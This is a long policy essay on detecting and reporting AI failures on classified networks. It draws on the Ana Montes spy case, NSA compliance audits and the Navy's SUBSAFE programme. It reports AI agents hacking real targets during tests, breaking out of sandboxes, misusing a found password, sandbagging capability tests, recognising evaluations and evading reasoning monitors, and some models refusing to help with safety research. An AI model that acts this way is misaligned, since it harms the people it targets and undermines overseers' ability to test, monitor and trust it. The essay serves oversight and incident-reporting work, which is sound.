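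Montes worked on an unclassified 1998 Pentagon report that called the threat from Cuba's military "negligible". Havana would have wanted her to write this, but it may also have been true. The Lexington Institute's *"True Believer" Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* points out that the Bush administration had not revised the report, although a more alarming one would have suited its politics. SpyTalk's *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent*, a review of a book about the case, also questions the book's use of "disinformation" for her papers, which described a Cuban military in decline. As with the hawks of Team B, knowing the author's motive does not tell us whether the conclusion was right.

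Reviewers could look for slant in what she left out. Suppose an honest analyst omits 20 percent of the relevant reports that make Cuba look harmless and 20 percent of those that make it look dangerous, and a slanted one raises only the second figure, to 30 percent. Reviewers would need about 290 reports of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. They would also need a list of everything she had read and would have to agree on which reports were relevant. Even then, they could miss an analyst who was honest in 99 papers and left out one decisive report in the hundredth.

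### Where a model differs from a spy

That comparison is much easier with a model. Investigators can run thousands of copies, give half of them a report that makes Cuba look harmless and the other half an equally important one that makes it look dangerous, and count how often each report reaches the summary. Researchers can also record and partly interpret a model's internal calculations, whereas the closest equivalent for Montes was the polygraph.

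A model has no private life either, which both helps and hinders investigators. Montes met her handlers in Washington restaurants every two or three weeks, out of the agency's sight, whereas an AI system on a classified network does all its work on computers that the agency can log. But her secret life also produced the clues that exposed her, such as travel that matched the FBI's profile. Other people knew about her too, and the FBI agents who confronted her said their information came from a senior official in Cuban intelligence. A model that picked up an unintended aim during training would need no accomplice, so there might be nobody who could give it away.

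Copies of a misaligned model could also affect more analysis than Montes did, because she covered one country at a time and they could draft papers about all of them. If another copy reviewed the drafts, it would probably have the same aim as the model that wrote them, which is worse than the correlated errors of models that are merely unreliable.

The comparison with Montes is unfair to AI systems in one respect. She stayed loyal to Cuba for 16 years, but no public evidence shows that any AI system in use has a secret aim that lasts from one task to the next.

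### Four teams and a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find such an aim by deliberately planting one in a model. Developers often train a model using a second model, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

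Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour and using software that picks out concepts from its internal calculations.

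The result is encouraging, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams could also search for the documents that the aim came from. Real investigators may not be able to do this, because an aim that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it. Every team investigated a model with a hidden aim, so the experiment could not show how often investigators would wrongly report one. A fairer trial would give some teams an ordinary model without telling them.

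Like the fourth team, an intelligence agency that buys a commercial model may be able to question the model but not examine its training data. The developer has that data but cannot see what the model does with classified files. An audit would have the best chance of success if the auditors could see both, which would require either giving security clearances to some of the developer's staff or letting the agency's experts examine the model and its training data.

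Other researchers have since extended this kind of contest to models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). If an agency uses capability tests to help decide what an AI agent may access, a model that hides its skill at breaking into computers will look safe to connect to a sensitive network.

Auditors can also test whether a model misbehaves when given the chance. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what a model can do. In one set of tests, the institute used four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the models often refused to help with such research, which hinders the work but is easy to notice.

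### The UK institute investigates its own incident

The institute also had a failure of its own, in its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5 and other models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs, in ten of which agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The 19 actions included trying to insert malicious code into a real software project and creating fake online identities to deceive people, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute says no harm resulted.

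As with Montes's travel vouchers, the clue came from outside the work itself. Someone who read only the agents' scores on the hacking tests might have seen nothing wrong.

At first the researchers could not tell when the agent had understood its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional. The diagnosis depends on this, because a model that attacks a real person it thinks is fictional needs better information, while one that knows the person is real and attacks anyway has a fault in how it chooses its actions.

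AISI therefore replayed the scenario with changes. Its inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

These results count against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. If that were so, the correction should have made some difference. The results also show that we can learn little by asking a model about its values. Similarly, when an investigator asked Montes about her loyalty in 1986, she professed it strongly.

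However, the replay does not establish what the model believed, because someone who suspects that a scenario is staged has no reason to accept a note inside it as proof that it is real. The attacks are also not evidence of a hidden aim, because they served the hacking task the institute had set, just as Anthropic's visa applications served the task of filling in a form.

As a post-mortem, the inquiry compares well with those of intelligence and military agencies. The institute disclosed its own failure and published a diagnosis within three months of discovering the failure. It also tested its explanation by rerunning the events with one thing changed, which nobody could do with the analysts who believed Curveball. The main weakness is that the institute investigated itself. After its own, separate security incidents, Anthropic instead signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation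 that evaluates AI systems, to investigate for eight weeks or longer. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

The inquiry also covered newer Claude models. They attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the same scenario, but more often said they were being tested.

### What suspicion does to a test

That last detail makes the improvement hard to interpret. A model might attack in 20 percent of runs when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects nothing, testers will record attacks in 20 percent of runs. If a later version suspects a test in nine runs out of ten, they will record attacks in 2 percent. The later version would look ten times safer but be just as dangerous in real use.

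AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. The UK institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily believe it was, and some of these cases may have been passing remarks. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models in Anthropic's tests, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was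 better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96 percent of runs. If testers trust only the runs in which it does not, they can use just 40 out of 1,000. If the model behaves well in all 40, they can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 7 percent of such cases. If they could use all 1,000 runs and the model behaved well in every one, that limit would be 0.3 percent.

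Even in those 40 runs, the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. In the UK institute's tests of coding assistants, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could distinguish tests from real use.

A test can still be useful when the model suspects that people are watching. If the model attacks a target anyway, that is strong evidence of a problem, while good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety. Such a test can therefore justify keeping a model off a classified network more easily than letting it on.

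### Do visible lapses say anything about hidden ones?

The case for optimism is that the known lapses are mostly clumsy and are becoming rarer. The agents in the UK tests sent enough data out of the building for a security team to notice. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, Help Net Security reports. A system with a secret aim and the skill to hide it would be unlikely to draw attention to itself by breaking rules for a minor task. On this view, the systems are careless rather than disloyal, and developers are making them more careful.

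Sceptics answer that developers can count and correct only the lapses they see. Suppose a model commits 100 lapses, 90 visible and ten hidden, and training removes 81 of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones. The developer will report a fall of 90 percent, from 90 lapses to nine. The true total will have fallen from 100 to 19, still a great improvement, but ten of the remaining 19 will be hidden. The result will be worse if training also teaches the model to conceal some lapses instead of avoiding them.

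The Montes file supports the sceptics up to a point. Her visible lapses were claiming a degree she did not have and making a false statement on her application. Officials noticed both, discussed them and let them go, and neither led them to the espionage. After that her record became cleaner because she had learned to be careful.

But Montes knew what she wanted to hide, and this is the part of the comparison with the least evidence in current models. The optimists are probably right about most of the failures so far. Their evidence is much weaker as a forecast, because the models with the fewest visible lapses are also among those that most often suspect they are being tested. A drop in lapses could mean that models are behaving better, or only that they are recognising tests better.

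Agencies could gather better evidence by testing models during ordinary work, when a model has less reason to expect a test. They could leave a harmless file with a tempting password in a real working folder and record whether the model opens it. They could also add an invented but decisive report to a real set of documents, sometimes favouring one side and sometimes the other, and check whether it reaches the summary. Someone would have to remove the invented report before any policymaker read the result. If models misbehaved as often in these cases as in announced tests, the announced tests would deserve more trust.

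A model that learned of such checks might treat every task as a possible test. That suspicion would make its aims harder to discover, but could also restrain the model. The DoD Office of Inspector General thought the DIA's warnings about monitoring might have deterred Montes from downloading classified files, and found no evidence that she ever carried any out of the building. But she still memorised what she read there and passed it to the Cubans.

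## Who is told when an AI system fails on a classified network?

An agency that catches a model opening a forbidden file must decide whom to tell. If only its own security office knows, another agency may give the same model the same access the next day. Secret organisations have faced this problem with other kinds of fault. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Navy's submarine force both set up systems to track faults continuously instead of waiting for a scandal, with very different results.

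### The NSA's count of its own violations

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and the law limits what it may collect and keep about Americans. Its staff log breaches of these limits as incidents. Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, described an internal audit that counted 2,776 incidents in the year to May 2012. Most were unintended, and one in ten came from a typing error. The audit covered only NSA sites in the Washington area, and three officials said the total would be substantially higher if it included the other sites.

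The agency's compliance director, John DeLong, replied that it ran about 20 million database queries a month, so its errors came to "parts per million", according to ABC News' *NSA* (2013). Dividing the audit's total by a year of queries gives about 12 incidents per million. That is reassuring about careless typing, but it is not a true error rate, because some of the incidents were not queries. One of them covered 3,032 files of call records that a court had ordered the NSA to destroy. The count also leaves out breaches that nobody noticed.

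The audit was meant for the agency's top leaders. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, got a copy only after the *Washington Post* asked her staff about it. Members of Congress could read the government's regular compliance reports in a secure room, but they could not take notes, and fewer than a tenth of them had an aide cleared to read the reports and explain them.

In 2008 the NSA intercepted a "large number" of calls from Washington, DC, because a programming mistake confused the city's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20. The agency did not send its review of the mistake to its own oversight staff. According to a secret memo, there were "no defects to report" because the error had captured only metadata, such as phone numbers and call times.

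The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has authority over some NSA operations, also did not learn of a program that gathered data from fibre-optic cables until it had been running for months. In October 2011 the judges ruled the program unconstitutional and told the NSA to add privacy protections or stop. Training material told NSA staff to leave "extraneous information" out of forms for the Justice Department and ODNI, though a senior official said these overseers could also see the full records.

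The NSA was fairly good at recording its mistakes but much worse at reporting them to people who could order it to stop. When the court did hear about the cable program, it acted. The agency quadrupled its oversight staff after serious violations in 2009, yet the rate of recorded breaches rose through 2011 and early 2012. More staff will find more breaches, so the rise doesn't show that behaviour got worse. The public learned of the audit only because Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked it.

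### How the Navy certifies submarines

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that nobody knows the exact cause, but that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 such joints with ultrasound, provided that this did not delay the ship. The shipyard found that 14 percent of the tested joints were substandard, but the submarine still sailed. If those joints were typical, the submarine had more than 400 bad ones.

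Within two months the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to ensure that a submarine keeps water out and can recover if some gets in. Other programs deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Everyone who works on a critical part must sign a record of what they did and how they tested it, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. The Navy will not certify a part without this record, however good the work was. Anyone who later opens up a certified system must also document that work before the system is certified again.

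Before a submarine goes to sea, the Navy audits a sample of its records and equipment. It also audits the shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters that do the work. Three officials then have to agree on the certification: an engineering authority, the safety office and the program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule. They belong to independent organisations, and any of them can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem.

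Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the forty years from then to Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The old rate would have produced about 13 losses. Better designs probably account for some of the improvement, since the earlier figure includes boats from the First World War, but losing no certified submarines is still impressive.

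The program had weakened by the mid-1980s, when the Navy's own audits and a review by senior engineers found complacency "fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy found these problems before another submarine sank, and it set up the independent safety office in 1985.

The Navy's SUBSAFE program requires evidence that a submarine is safe before it may dive, while the NSA's log recorded breaches after they happened. The Navy also had stronger reasons to be honest with itself, because designers and senior managers routinely join sea trials and a sinking is impossible to hide. An American whose call the NSA wrongly intercepts will probably never find out. Most AI failures on a classified network resemble the NSA's errors in this respect, because the people they affect may not know that anything went wrong.

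### Which rules cover AI incidents?

The public rules on AI incidents mostly bind the companies that build models, not the agencies that use them in secret. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum also rescinds the old one's "associated guidance", which appears to cover the framework that had governed agencies' own use of AI.

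The new memorandum orders a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and a classified annex, both by 3 September 2026. The duty to report therefore depends on documents other than the memorandum, at least one of them secret. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance, lost data or leaks, but never uses the term elsewhere. The definition also fits some control incidents poorly, because an agent that exceeds its permissions may leak nothing and perform very well.

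The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The same people would therefore be responsible for a failure and for deciding how far to report it. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum tells agencies little about how to protect people's rights.

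Older rules fill some of the gap. ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, covers audits and user feedback. According to Lauver (2022), in *Cybersecurity memo standardizes federal incident response*, a 2022 memorandum required agencies with national security systems to communicate with the NSA's director about cybersecurity. The director is the "National Manager" for those systems, a role that Trump's memorandum still mentions. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), the government's general guide for handling computer incidents, covers only civilian agencies.

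In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI that Trump had just created, took its first action, prompted by the visa applications that Anthropic's model had filed (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It told companies that disclosing and fixing such incidents was a national security obligation, but named no penalty for failing to do so (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relaying Axios). The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

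The task force then asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for these reports, according to Hoefer. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Clayton and Michael are both senior officials at organisations that use AI on secret work. They may be more interested in learning about developers' incidents than in sharing their own organisations' incidents with developers or anyone else.

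The task force has 120 days to write a report, so the report should appear in early 2027. It will reportedly cover how companies report incidents and how Washington should respond (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*).

Also in October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies ask companies to limit what an agent can reach, prepare their staff for incidents, watch for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring works. If an incident occurs, companies should preserve the evidence, stop the activity and strengthen containment before they restart. The last three practices are to work with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, and Hoefer describes channels for reporting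 both to the three agencies.

The practices "may also apply" to organisations that only use such agents, which could include an intelligence agency. One that would suit a classified network well is that companies should expect agents to find and exploit badly configured systems frequently. An agency that followed this practice would not assume that a folder is safe just because nobody has told the agent the password.

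State and European laws are more binding but apply only in narrow circumstances. The table draws mainly on *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same kind of developer, from 2027 | 72 hours |
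| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |

Fischer and Presta find that no AI agent's breakout so far has clearly met the bar for a report under the three state laws. California officials said that even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet that bar, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required a report.

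The EU Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer still has duties for the same model's civilian use, but it can't report failures it never hears about. A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight and reporting for advanced AI, in July 2026, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill had not become law by early December.

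### One incident, followed through the system

Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent to summarise reports on a foreign shipyard. They are working on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. The agent lacks permission to open one folder, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old script. Its summary is excellent, but it includes a fact from a compartment the analyst isn't cleared for. Two days later she realises this and tells her security officer. This incident is invented, as are the people's reactions, but the reporting channels are real.

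The security officer treats the case as a leak between compartments. He deletes the summary, changes the password and asks the analyst whether she did anything wrong. These steps are sensible, but if his form has a box for leaks and none for actions that an agent took on its own, the record will describe only a badly stored password. The NSA's area-code error went unreported in much the same way, because somebody decided that it belonged to a category that didn't require reporting.

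**The agency's AI staff** hear about the failure if the officer forwards the case or if the analyst also sends feedback about the tool. She has little reason to, because the tool answered her question well.

**The NSA.** Breaking a security policy counts as a cybersecurity incident under the federal definition that NIST, NSA and CISA quote, so the NSA may hear that someone misused a password. It would be less likely to hear about a failure that compromised no computer or file, such as the agent deliberately leaving a report out of the summary, because a rule about cybersecurity would not clearly apply.

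**The inspector general.** This office learns of the case only if someone complains or if its auditors happen to examine the system.

By law, agencies must tell **the congressional intelligence committees** about any "significant intelligence failure". The agency makes the first judgment about what is significant, and one misused password with no known harm is unlikely to qualify.

**The developer** finds out only if the agency chooses to tell it or a contract requires the agency to. The White House demand, the state laws and the EU Act don't help, because they all depend on what the developer knows.

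The matter most likely ends in the security office, with the case closed and the password changed. Everyone has done the job their own rules describe, and nobody has concealed anything, but nobody is clearly responsible under those rules for asking why the agent went looking for a password.

### The developer and the second agency

The developer may be the only one who can answer that question, but it would need the agent's logs. On an air-gapped network, the agency keeps the logs, and the developer can read them only if the agency lets the developer's cleared staff in or sends a copy out.

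Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe a similar problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model can't see what happens to it, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover everyone in the chain from developer to user. An agency running a commercial model on a classified network is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so reports would have to come from the agency.

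The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts. The restriction is reasonable, since a commander should not lose a system during an operation because a supplier objects. But a developer that discovers a dangerous fault must also persuade the agency before switching the model off or repairing it, and may have to do so without seeing how the agency uses it.

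A developer can more easily warn the government than the reverse, because it can describe a fault in its commercial product without revealing any secrets. But these warnings can be slow. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

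Developers can also warn each other. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but finds it unclear how they used it. Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment in September 2026, along with six more incidents.

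When a model fails at one agency, another agency that runs the same model may get no warning. The memorandum directed agencies to start exchanging AI models and data across their networks by early October 2026. Its public text does not direct them to exchange reports of those models' failures, so a faulty model could reach other agencies before any report of the fault does.

Sharing matters most for rare faults. Suppose an agent misuses a password once in 20,000 sessions, and ten agencies each run 10,000 sessions a month. In a given month, any one agency has a 39 percent chance of seeing this happen at least once and a 9 percent chance of seeing it twice. It could easily dismiss a single case as a fluke. All ten together would expect five cases and have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least two. (This assumes that they notice every case, which they would not.)

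### What better reporting would cost

GovAI's brief recommends that states and the EU require reports of near misses, and of incidents that occur while a company is training, testing or using its own models. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to identify which agent took an action, and rules on which data developers must preserve. In a trial scheme, companies that report early and candidly would get some legal protection, and regulators would check that those companies had fixed the fault and shared the lesson.

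The brief is about companies, but much of it would suit agencies too. A company's internal use of its own model resembles classified use because outsiders can't see either one. Preserving data would be especially valuable, since the agent's log from the day it found the password is the only good evidence of why it used that password.

The usual objection is that reports would expose intelligence sources. The risk depends on the kind of failure. An agency could describe the shipyard incident in an unclassified notice like this:

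> An AI agent using version 4 of a commercial model lacked permission to open a folder. It found an administrator's password in a script and used it, though the user had not asked it to. No alarm went off, and a person noticed two days later. Recommended checks include searching shared folders for stored passwords and reviewing agents' logs for failed attempts to open files.

Another agency could act on this notice without knowing that anyone was watching a shipyard. Many control incidents involve permissions, so notices like this should often be possible. Mistakes in reading intelligence are harder to describe safely. If a translation tool misses that an officer calls his missiles "the pipes", the useful detail is the code word, and a foreign service that read it would know whose messages the Americans had intercepted. Such a report would have to stay among people with the right access.

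Removing detail also makes a notice less useful, as the NSA's instructions to use generic language show. A notice that mentions only "an access control issue" reveals no secrets, but readers learn nothing from it. A small group of cleared people outside the agency should therefore be able to read the full account and check that the short version is fair.

Reports can also reveal weaknesses to adversaries. A foreign spy who reads about the password would still need a way into an air-gapped network. It would be far more dangerous to publish that a certain sentence, hidden in an email, makes a triage tool skip the message. An agency could warn only the developer and other users until they have a fix. If the model is on public sale, however, adversaries can look for the same weakness themselves, so keeping quiet gains the agency less time.

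Candour is harder to protect because, as Hoefer points out, a good incident report records what failed, when the company knew and which safeguards fell short, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The task force has urged regulators to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. This protection could also shelter a negligent company. Limiting it to prompt, complete reports would help, because a company that hid a fault for months would then get no protection.

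Agency staff have different fears. The analyst in the example might expect to lose her clearance over a leak she did not cause. An agency that wants to hear about near misses should promise not to punish people for reporting them, and keep that promise when a report is embarrassing.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, alongside mandatory and voluntary reporting. To work on classified cases, its investigators would need clearances, the affected agency's logs and the developer's training data. Every additional person with such broad access is a security risk, as Ana Montes was. The investigators would also depend on the agencies they investigate for that access. A director who disliked their findings could revoke their clearances or withhold their report, as Central Command has done with its inquiry into Minab. Congress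 could make this harder by giving the investigators fixed terms and having them report directly to the intelligence committees.

Investigators of this kind could explain a failure but would have no power to prevent another. After 129 people died on a submarine, the Navy accepted delays for the sake of safety and gave its safety office the power to hold up a submarine's certification. An intelligence agency could refuse to connect an agent to several compartments until its developer, its users and an independent safety office had each put their test results on file. The agency would have to repeat some tests after every update, much as the Navy does when someone opens a certified pipe. This would be slow, and the memorandum requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay".
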